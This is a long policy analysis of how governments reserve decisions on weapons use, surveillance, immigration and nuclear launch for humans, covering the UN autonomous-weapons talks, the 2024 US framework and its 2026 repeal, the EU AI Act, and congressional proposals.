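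China supports a ban, but only on a very small class of weapons. Its 2022 working paper separates "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones and gives the unacceptable kind five characteristics: they are lethal, they operate without human intervention or control throughout the task, they can't be stopped once started, they kill regardless of conditions and targets, and they learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, so fitting an off switch would be enough to make it acceptable. A weapon with all five would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy, so a force would have little reason to buy one.

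Russia accepts human control but rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" as undefined. The Arms Control Association reports that in its comments to the UN in December 2024, Russia also opposed writing "context-appropriate human control and judgement" or "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" into international agreements. These were the central terms of the text then under negotiation at the UN.

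Israel has told the same talks that human judgment will be part of any process involving such weapons, and that people exercise it throughout the weapons' life cycle. That cycle includes design, testing and programming, so a person can contribute all the judgment long before anyone launches the weapon. India has been wary of any new rules. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*, lists India with the United States, Russia, Britain and Israel among the opponents when the talks failed that year, and in 2023 India voted against a General Assembly resolution on the subject. Its clearest commitment came in 2019, when it joined the other parties to the talks in endorsing eleven guiding principles, one of which is that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons.

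### One munition under nine policies

A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and then dives on it. Suppose an operator sends one to a ten-by-ten-kilometre area behind the front, with instructions to search for forty minutes and destroy the first armoured vehicle of a certain model. The operator can call the munition back until it dives, but nobody sees the vehicle before the munition hits it.

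Under the American directive, this is an autonomous weapon because the operator has selected a model of vehicle rather than a particular group of vehicles. It is not defensive, so it needs the senior review or a waiver. If the operator had picked out one column of vehicles and sent the munition after it, the weapon would have been semi-autonomous and needed no review.

| Government | What it rules out or requires | Would it allow the munition? |
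|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", plus review | Yes, after approval or a waiver |
| France | No fully autonomous lethal weapons | Yes, because commanders set the area, the time and the type of target |
| Britain | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Yes, if those limits suit the place |
| Germany | No lethal weapons entirely removed from human control | Yes |
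| Japan | No fully autonomous lethal weapons; meaningful human control | Unclear, because it depends on whether setting the limits is enough |
| China | No weapons with all five characteristics | Yes |
| Russia | Human control, by various means | Yes |
| Israel | Human judgment during the life cycle | Yes |
| India | Human responsibility | Yes |

These verdicts are interpretations of the published wording. A government might well refuse the munition for other reasons. The ordinary law of war also applies to all nine, and it requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. Firing this munition into a crowded town could therefore be illegal whichever of these policies applied.

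Still, the table shows that the special rules on autonomy add little. None of the nine clearly forbids a weapon from choosing whom to attack within a set area. They forbid only weapons that have no limits or that change the limits they were given.

The result hardly changes if the munition targets people with rifles instead of vehicles, because none of the nine formulas singles out weapons that target people. Mistakes become much more likely, though, because a sensor has to tell a fighter from a hunter, or from a soldier who is surrendering. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the law of war, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that the presence of a person can trigger, or whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC would also limit other autonomous weapons to targets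 that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, because a civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may be back in civilian use when the weapon strikes. Under these rules the munition could target armoured vehicles but not riflemen.

### Is a vague standard better than none?

Article 36, the group behind the fire-button example, proposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to exclude empty forms of approval. In a 2016 paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes divided it into four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action with a chance to intervene; and accountability. By these criteria, the person at the button lacks meaningful control because they don't have enough information.

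American officials had a reasonable case for preferring "judgment" to "control". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States argued that what matters is whether a weapon carries out its commander's intentions, and that more manual control does not always help. A gunner has full manual control over an unguided shell until it is fired, but a homing missile, which steers itself, is more likely to hit the intended target. A rule that rewards manual control for its own sake could therefore favour the less accurate weapon.

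The American argument that the right amount of human judgment depends on the setting is also good. The crew of a warship under attack from twenty missiles may have seconds to respond, and if someone has to approve every shot, some missiles will get through. The targets are missiles over open water, so the risk to civilians is small. In a city that risk is large, and there is often time to examine a target before firing. No single fixed requirement could protect civilians in the city without endangering the ship.

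Critics reply that a standard no one can fail does not reserve any decisions for humans. One test is to ask a supporter of the wording to describe a weapon that a military might actually want and that the wording would forbid. This is difficult for most of the formulas above.

Courts routinely apply the standard of "reasonable care", which is no more precise than "appropriate levels of human judgment". But people do fail the standard of reasonable care. The judges who apply it have no stake in the case and publish their reasons, so after enough cases a driver or a surgeon can tell roughly what it demands. Officials of the department that wants the weapon apply the Pentagon's standard, and the directive does not oblige them to publish what they approve or refuse, so "appropriate" never acquires a meaning that outsiders can use.

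### The UN text on human control

The UN talks came closest to a standard that varies with the setting but that a state can still fail to meet. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and has 128 parties. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts chaired by the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch worked on a draft that delegates called the rolling text.

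The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its 18 December version, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon must do all three, so it falls outside the text if a person does any one of them. The loitering munition falls inside it, since the draft adds that a weapon is not excluded just because an operator sets the target's parameters.

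The key phrase is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American "judgment" with the "control" that other states wanted. The phrase itself is as loose as its rivals, and delegates were still arguing over its meaning in September 2025, as Reaching Critical Will (2025) reported. What distinguishes the draft is a list of measures underneath. States should

- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself,
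- keep the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without a human, including through learning during the operation,
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself,
- have a human assess the legal obligations,
- restrict it to military objects within a defined perimeter.

Commanders at sea and in cities could set very different limits under this list, but each would have to set some, and an investigator could later compare those limits with what the weapon did. The munition in the example would probably meet the list's requirements, but one sent out with no time limit would not.

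The draft had weaknesses even then. It listed measures that states "should" take, and it called human control "needed" only to ensure that weapons comply with existing law. An earlier version, from November 2024, had prohibited the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Human Rights Watch (2026) objected in January that the newer text no longer made clear that a lack of such control warrants a prohibition.

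By July 2026 the draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, but it no longer included the restriction to military objects. The ICRC regretted its removal but still considered the draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

It was weakened at the group's last session. On 4 September, the final day, Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) reported that American and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt. The group adopted a report by consensus that day, after heavy cuts. The United States and Russia had forced out several safeguards, including a requirement for humans to review targets that AI selects, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation. 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese state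 news agency report on the same investigation, adds that requirements for systems to work predictably and reliably were also removed, as was a requirement to consider ethics. The editing took place in a closed meeting. The two countries brought about ten lawyers each, and smaller delegations could not keep up.

The requirement for human review is the most important of these losses. Read strictly, it would have ruled out the loitering munition, since nobody reviews the vehicle it picks. The removal of "predictable" and "reliable" matches the objections Russia had raised in 2024. It is harder to reconcile with American policy, because the Pentagon's directive lists reliability among its ethical principles for AI and requires testing to confirm that weapons function as anticipated. The United States was apparently willing to impose these requirements on itself but not to accept them in an international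 text. ThePrint reported in March that the United States, like Russia, argues that existing law is enough.

Supporters of a treaty were still willing to work from the report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called it a sufficient foundation for negotiations, although it did not reflect all the progress the group had made.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

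The convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, had to decide whether to negotiate. In September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By the middle of the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to finish a treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. The main proposal allowed until 2028 for this.

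But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), who plainly favours a treaty, followed the wording through the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The proposal began as a mandate to "negotiate" a legally binding protocol. By Thursday evening, the text listed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday night the majority gave up the binding protocol, hoping to win the support of Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen still read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".

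The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle what it will contain or whether it will be binding. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. The talks will continue until 2028, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Governments did this in 1997 and 2008, when they negotiated separate treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions after failing to get full bans through this convention. Britain, France, Germany and Japan joined both treaties, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way could easily end up without those five countries too.

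## Which decisions other than weapons use have been reserved?

Governments also use software to help decide whom to watch, whom to admit, whom to detain and when to break into another country's computers. Probably the fullest list by one government of what AI may do in such work is the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The Biden administration issued it in October 2024 along with the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), which directed agencies to adopt AI for national security and manage the risks. (The Trump administration has since issued a memorandum of its own.)

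### What the American framework prohibited

The framework applied to AI in "national security systems", the government's computer systems for intelligence, military command and similar work. It contained nine prohibitions, five of which banned certain purposes. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion from biometric data alone. Two of the five prohibited only "unlawfully" suppressing speech or disadvantaging people, which was already illegal.

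The remaining four dealt with how people and software divide the work.

| Subject | What agencies could not do | What they could leave to software |
|---|---|---|
| Casualty estimates before a strike | Use AI estimates without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff | The estimate itself, with both safeguards |
| Immigration status, including asylum | Let AI make the final determination | Assessing the case and recommending an outcome |
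| Intelligence reports | Circulate reports based solely on AI output without a warning | The whole report, with a warning |
| Nuclear employment | Use AI to remove the human from actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision | Helping that human, and any step that is not "critical" |

The immigration clause reserved only the final determination for humans. The White House put "determining an individual's immigration classification" on a separate list of uses that it allowed with safeguards, so software could do everything up to the decision. If a program reads an asylum claim, compares it with reports on the applicant's home country and recommends refusal, an officer who reads the recommendation and signs it has made the final determination. The clause also applied only to national security systems, and AI outside them came under different federal rules.

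The intelligence clause reserved nothing for a human. An agency could circulate analysis that no analyst had worked on, as long as it warned readers. That warning is much less useful to a president with ten minutes to decide than to someone with time to look for other evidence.

For air strikes, the clause on casualty estimates mattered most, because the commander who approves a strike has to rely on the estimate. The framework let software produce the estimate, but the trained staff responsible for such estimates had to oversee it with "appropriate levels of judgment and care". This standard is close to the one in the Pentagon's weapons directive and just as loose. It leaves open whether the overseer must recount the people in the building or only glance at the screen.

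Only the nuclear clause kept a person in both the analysis and the decision. It repeated the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost word for word, but as an instruction to agencies. Its weakness was that the introduction to all nine prohibitions barred agencies only from using AI "with the intent or purpose to" do the things listed. A department that replaced its warning analysts with software would have broken the rule. If the analysts kept their jobs but gradually stopped checking the software's output, it would be hard to show that anyone had intended to remove them from the analysis.

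### What it allowed with human oversight

The framework classed a use of AI as "high-impact" if the output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to, for example, national security, human rights or safety. Its examples included

- tracking or identifying people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or police action,
- classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or other security threat,
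- determining someone's immigration status,
- designing or testing sensitive chemical, biological or nuclear materials that could become weapons by accident,
- producing finished intelligence analysis by AI alone.

Agencies could do all of this if they followed a set of minimum practices. They had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and guard against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. They also had to ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight". Because of the "and/or", agencies could have a person supervise the system without approving each result.

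The list did cover part of the targeting process. Classifying a person as a terrorist counted as high-impact if it informed actions that could affect their "safety", which would include a drone strike. The Pentagon's weapons directive does not govern software that only nominates targets, so the framework filled a gap, but only by requiring oversight.

The White House let each agency's chief AI officer waive any of the minimum practices, including oversight, for up to a year if following the practice would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations" or would increase certain risks. The officer could renew the waiver. The officer had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days, but the public would see only yearly totals. Officers could not waive the nine prohibitions, which made the prohibitions much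 firmer than the rest of the framework.

Under the framework, an agency was supposed to notify a government employee if AI contributed to an adverse employment decision about them and, where practicable, have a person consider any appeal. The framework did not give these protections to people whom software had helped classify as security threats, such as suspected terrorists.

Under a footnote in the framework, private parties had no right to enforce any of these rules against the government in court. A committee of deputies at the National Security Council could amend the framework. Departments could also add their own prohibited or high-impact uses, using classified annexes where necessary, so the public lists may have been incomplete.

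### The European Union's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act is a law, and its scope is nearly the opposite of the American framework's. It regulates "high-risk" systems, including many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or asylum. Developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The overseer must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. An overseer who never finds a reason to use these powers can still be complying, so the article generally requires a human on the loop.

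It is much stricter about biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera feed to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule is unusually concrete about how many people must take part, what they must do and what has to wait for them, so an inspector could ask who confirmed a given match and when. Separate verification matters because a second checker who sees the first one's answer may just agree with it.

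The exceptions weaken the rule in fields where a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest or deportation. The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also allows the person operating the system to count as one of the two, so the operator may need only one colleague to confirm the match.

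These duties do not apply yet. EU lawmakers postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for most high-risk uses, including biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

They will never apply to most of the decisions discussed so far. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, an area that the EU treaties leave largely to the member states. Under the EU's most concrete rule on human approval, two people will have to confirm a face recognition match before a stadium can use it to turn away a banned fan, where the law allows this at all. If an army used the same software to pick out a person for a drone strike, the Act would not require anyone to confirm the match, though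 the law of war and any national policy would still apply.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion somewhat. If the police borrow a military system for ordinary crime, the Act covers that use.

### Cyber operations and detention

Neither the framework nor the AI Act reserves the decision to launch a cyberattack for a person. The framework's high-impact list included malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight, if the software might behave unexpectedly, spread by itself or damage critical infrastructure. Agencies could use such software if they followed the minimum practices, which included human oversight. Since this software by definition runs without oversight, a person would presumably have had to exercise that oversight beforehand, when deciding whether to release it.

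The Pentagon's weapons directive expressly excludes cyber capabilities. Stricter rules may exist in secret, since the White House attached a classified annex to the 2024 memorandum and governments publish little about offensive cyber operations. But a secret rule would not count as a reservation, and nobody outside the government could hold officials to it.

The framework did not reserve detention for a human either. It banned AI from making final determinations in immigration cases but had no clause on the decision to detain. It treated classifying someone as a security threat as high-impact when this could affect their "liberty", so the analysis that leads to an arrest needed safeguards. Ordinary criminal procedure gives many detention decisions to police officers and judges, but this is a general allocation of authority, not a commitment about the use of machines.

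EU data-protection law bars the police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on someone by automated processing alone, unless a law authorises this and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. An arrest would presumably count. How much the rule protects people depends on how "alone" is interpreted. Under the similar rule for businesses, the EU's top court has treated a credit score as itself the decision when a lender relies heavily on it. The police rule does not cover national security.

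### A proposal to reserve control of AI itself

The widest proposal so far covers AI in general. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, and Burnham wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until then to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

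Prime Minister Burnham's main worry is that AI could soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Burnham quoted a letter, dated the day before, from Britain's AI Security Institute (2026), a government body that tests advanced models. The institute wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and warned that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. It said it was "highly uncertain" about this.

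The proposal has four principles. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, gives a transcript of the parliamentary exchange, in which Burnham asked for

- control, meaning that AI does what people want and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene,
- openness from developers about risks, with rapid reports of incidents,
- checks by independent experts, possibly working inside the AI companies,
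- a focus on the benefits of AI, while keeping powerful models away from bad actors.

None of these names a decision that a person must make. The principle of control comes closest, but it calls only for people to be able to step in, which is a human on the loop. Given Burnham's worry about self-improvement, the obvious decision to reserve would be whether to build a more capable AI system. A compact could forbid an AI system to start training its successor until a person approves. As the principles stand, a company could let AI design, train and test its next model while a manager watched and could stop the work. Even a rule requiring the manager's approval could leave the manager in the same position as the person at the fire button if the AI alone understood the design.

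The proposal is also aimed mainly at companies, while the nuclear and weapons pledges concern a state's own armed forces. The government's announcement does not mention weapons, but "AI systems", read literally, would include military ones, even those in nuclear command and control. In 2025, before Burnham took office, Britain voted against a UN resolution that demanded human control over those nuclear systems.

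This promise would be harder to keep than the nuclear one. A president can keep the launch decision by refusing to hand it over, but keeping control of advanced AI also requires technical methods that work. The Straits Times quotes the institute as finding "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. But in September a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). An existing body might be able to carry out independent checks. Burnham has offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries, and the institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets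 in Miami in December 2026.

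## Have governments rewritten or withdrawn their own reservations?

The American framework of 2024, with its nine prohibitions, lasted less than twenty months. In June 2026 President Trump rescinded the memorandum it belonged to and issued a much less specific one. Governments changed several other reservations between 2023 and 2026, and not all of them became weaker. In Congress, members of both parties have backed a bill that would turn some of the Pentagon's rules into law.

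### The nuclear sentence that disappeared in 2023

The first of these changes came under President Biden. In February 2023 the State Department published a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and invited other governments to join it. One sentence, adapted from wording that the United States, Britain and France had adopted six months earlier, asked states to maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing ...". The revised declaration of November 2023 omits this sentence.

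The declaration does not explain the omission. The department may have dropped the sentence to get as many signatures as possible. Most of the governments it approached have no nuclear weapons, so the sentence required nothing of them, and a nuclear-armed state outside the original three might have refused to join because of it. This is a guess, but it seems less likely that the United States had become less committed to the principle, because it endorsed almost the same sentence in Seoul in September 2024, and a month later the White House made it an instruction to American agencies.

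The deletion is therefore weak evidence about American nuclear policy. Its drawback was that the governments joining the declaration did not endorse the nuclear principle along with the rest.

### "Any lawful use"

The next change concerned software suppliers. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon on 9 January 2026 to adopt a policy requiring suppliers to let the military put their AI models to "any lawful use".

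Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, would not allow the Pentagon to use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens, and it rejected contract changes that removed these limits. On 27 February the Pentagon turned down the company's terms. Liang describes what the Pentagon did to Anthropic in February and March as "unprecedented coercive actions" against a prominent American technology firm. The government labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued in March.

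The lawsuits are about how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not require the Pentagon to keep a person involved in any decision.

A limit that a company writes into a contract can restrain a state more firmly than the state's own policy, though it is not a reservation, because the state has promised nothing. No American statute forbids a weapon that selects its own targets, and the Pentagon restricts such weapons through a directive that it can rewrite. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" therefore accepts in advance whatever the directive may later allow. Anthropic's limit would have continued to apply to its own models even if the Pentagon had rewritten the directive. It was also stricter than the existing policy, which lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons.

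Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) takes the rejection as evidence that the Pentagon will probably not keep serious limits on the weapons it develops. A contract dispute is weak evidence for that, because a government could sincerely want humans to make every decision to use force and still object to a company having a say in it, particularly if the company could cut off a tool in the middle of a war. The dispute does show that the Pentagon wanted to keep the option of using these models in fully autonomous weapons and was prepared to fight a major supplier over it.

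### What Memorandum 11 took away

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It "rescinds and replaces" Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 "and associated guidance". That guidance almost certainly includes the framework, which the Biden White House issued with the memorandum. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the old memorandum outdated and says it "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates".

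| Subject | 2024 framework | Memorandum 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use | Agencies may not use AI to remove the human from actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision | No clause |
| Casualty estimates before a strike | AI estimates need rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff | No clause |
| Immigration status | AI may not make the final determination | No clause |
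| Intelligence reports | Reports based solely on AI must carry a warning | No clause |
| Other high-impact uses | "Appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" | AI must be "controllable" |
| Speech and surveillance | No unlawful suppression of speech, no tracking of people solely for exercising their rights | No censorship, no "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" |

The new memorandum does not contain the words "nuclear" or "judgment", and it uses "human" only once, in a complaint that America's competitors use AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight".

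The nearest equivalent to a rule on human oversight in Trump's memorandum is its requirement that systems be controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". This describes a human on the loop at most. Because the definition includes monitoring outcomes, someone who reviews a strike afterwards and adjusts the software before the next one might satisfy it. The definition also doesn't require a person to do the monitoring.

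The memorandum also promises "rigorous oversight" of how agencies acquire and deploy AI. Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that it does not specify who would conduct the oversight or what it would involve. Tsotniashvili, an analyst, told the journal that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems."

Some of the lost rules may have returned in another form. Trump gave officials 90 days to write a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex. The policy should match the rules for other federal AI as far as is appropriate. A replacement rule in the annex would not be a reservation, since the public could not read it.

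The loss of the nuclear clause is the hardest to interpret. In May, a month before the repeal, the same administration had told the conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases". The repeal therefore probably removed the clause along with everything else in the framework, without any intention to change nuclear policy. Still, the clause was an instruction to agencies, while the promise in May was a statement to other governments. An official who wanted to automate part of the warning system in 2025 would have had to deal with a rule addressed to that official's own agency. In the public American texts, only the statement to the conference and the previous administration's posture review now cover "informing" the president. The statute, Section 1638, covers only what happens after the president decides.

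The memorandum's rules for companies are much firmer than its rules for machines. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can make exceptions for up to a year, and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. These exceptions let agencies keep a supplier, whereas a similar one-year waiver in the 2024 framework let them set aside safeguards such as human oversight.

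### Responsibility and the chain of command

Trump's memorandum emphasises the "chain of command" instead of human judgment, using the phrase four times. It defines this as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control to accomplish a lawful objective. The word "individuals" presumably excludes software, so an AI system could not hold a commander's position. But the chain of command would still be intact if a commander sent out a hundred autonomous munitions and never learned what they hit, because the definition covers only who has authority.

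The paragraph headed "Accountability" makes commanders and agency heads answerable for meeting "these obligations". The obligations in that paragraph concern censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, and it does not mention lethal force.

A defense official told NOTUS that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully. The official also said that, under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

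The directive does not require that. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update it, had already tried to correct this mistake. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), he complains that officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite "a U.S. military policy requirement that doesn’t even exist". The official's description might be accurate about current practice, but if the Pentagon meant it as a commitment, it could write the requirement into the next version of the directive.

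### The update to the weapons directive

Trump's memorandum ordered the Secretary of War to issue that next version within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.) By early December the Pentagon appeared not to have published an update, and the official text available was still the version that took effect on 25 January 2023. The department could have finished a new version and kept it internal, but that would be a change, since it cleared the 2023 version for public release.

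The order gives little detail about what the update should contain. The update must ensure that the department adopts AI deliberately and that the systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and it must fit the memorandum's policy of faster adoption. The secretary must then review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The previous version had stood for more than ten years before the Pentagon replaced it. Annual reviews could keep the rules in step with the technology, but each review is also an opportunity to relax a rule.

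In mid-June Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that the update would increase the risk of harm to civilians, and asked how the department would prevent this. A week later he had received no reply, NOTUS reports. Horowitz is less worried, and trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be outdated within six months.

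An update could weaken the directive without touching its most famous phrase, because changing a sentence or two in the glossary could change how many weapons senior officials review. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. If the new definition of a "specific target group" allows the swarm to hunt for the tanks one by one, the drones count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review. Otherwise, they are autonomous weapons.

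Changing the definitions could also strengthen the directive. CSIS proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The directive would then cover software that only finds or recommends targets, which it currently does not. Just Security calls for a similar change for AI agents that plan and carry out several steps themselves, because it is unclear how the present categories apply to them.

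Even a published update would not fully show how the policy works in practice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive and which weapons have gone through the review. The Pentagon could therefore relax its policy by approving more weapons under the existing text.

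### A command for autonomous warfare

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganising to use more of these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to help all the services adopt autonomous and robotic systems faster. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department wants to establish the command by 1 October 2027 and will ask Congress for the necessary legislation. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command, with instructions to connect troops directly with entrepreneurs and to move decisions and money closer to frontline units.

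On 30 November, the team issued a timetable that includes choosing a commander by 7 January 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the legislation.

None of this amends a reservation. The command will handle remotely piloted drones as well as autonomous ones, and the weapons directive will apply to it as it does to the rest of the department. But the memo's mission statement is about scale, cost and speed. Under the directive, officials review one type of weapon at a time and repeat the review after any substantial change to its algorithms. A command built for rapid adaptation will want to change its software often. Someone will have to decide whether each change is substantial, and the command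 will have a strong interest in avoiding another review.

### What Congress has tried to put into law

The main attempt to strengthen the American rules is in the Senate's draft of the annual defence act for fiscal 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June, five days after Trump signed Memorandum 11. The provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI mostly follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island. The Republican majority accepted them into the base text, so their support extends beyond the president's opponents. The committee also supports the technology itself, urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of it and recommending a separate command for robotics and autonomous systems.

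The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but attaches duties to it. As Liang describes them, covered systems would have to

- allow human operators to supervise them,
- include a way to intervene or to end the operation,
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control,
- give the people controlling them enough data to monitor them,
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets,
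- comply with the law of war, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The first four would move the American rule towards a human on the loop. The directive lets senior officials approve a weapon that nobody supervises after launch, whereas the Senate text would require some means of supervising and stopping it. Whether that text would allow a munition designed to keep seeking targets after the enemy jams its radio link would depend on the final wording. A manufacturer could argue that the weapon allows supervision whenever the link works.

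The duty to keep records matters because a loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes, so unless it transmits its data first, nobody can find out why it selected its target. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would write the directive's review process into law, so a future defense secretary could no longer abolish the review by signing a new directive. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would check that weapons work against realistic opponents, but the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds in the same year's budget request.

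Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft bill would essentially ban the use of AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The ban is less strict than it sounds because it leaves open what counts as appropriate, and NOTUS notes that the bill does not spell out what the judgment would look like. Commanders would also have to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.

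The nuclear clause is clearer. It would bar AI and autonomous technology from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties proposed a similar ban in 2023. The clause would be stronger in form than Section 1638, which only declares a policy, but it covers the decision to launch rather than its execution. Software could still assess the warning and rank the president's options. Once the president had decided, it could probably also transmit the order and fire the missiles, which Section 1638 discourages. The clause would more likely bar a computer that launches missiles if sensors indicate explosions in the capital, since its action is hard to describe as anything but a decision to launch.

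This clause also avoids the constitutional argument over whether Congress may limit the president's power to order a nuclear strike, because it would leave that power intact and only bar the president from delegating it to a machine.

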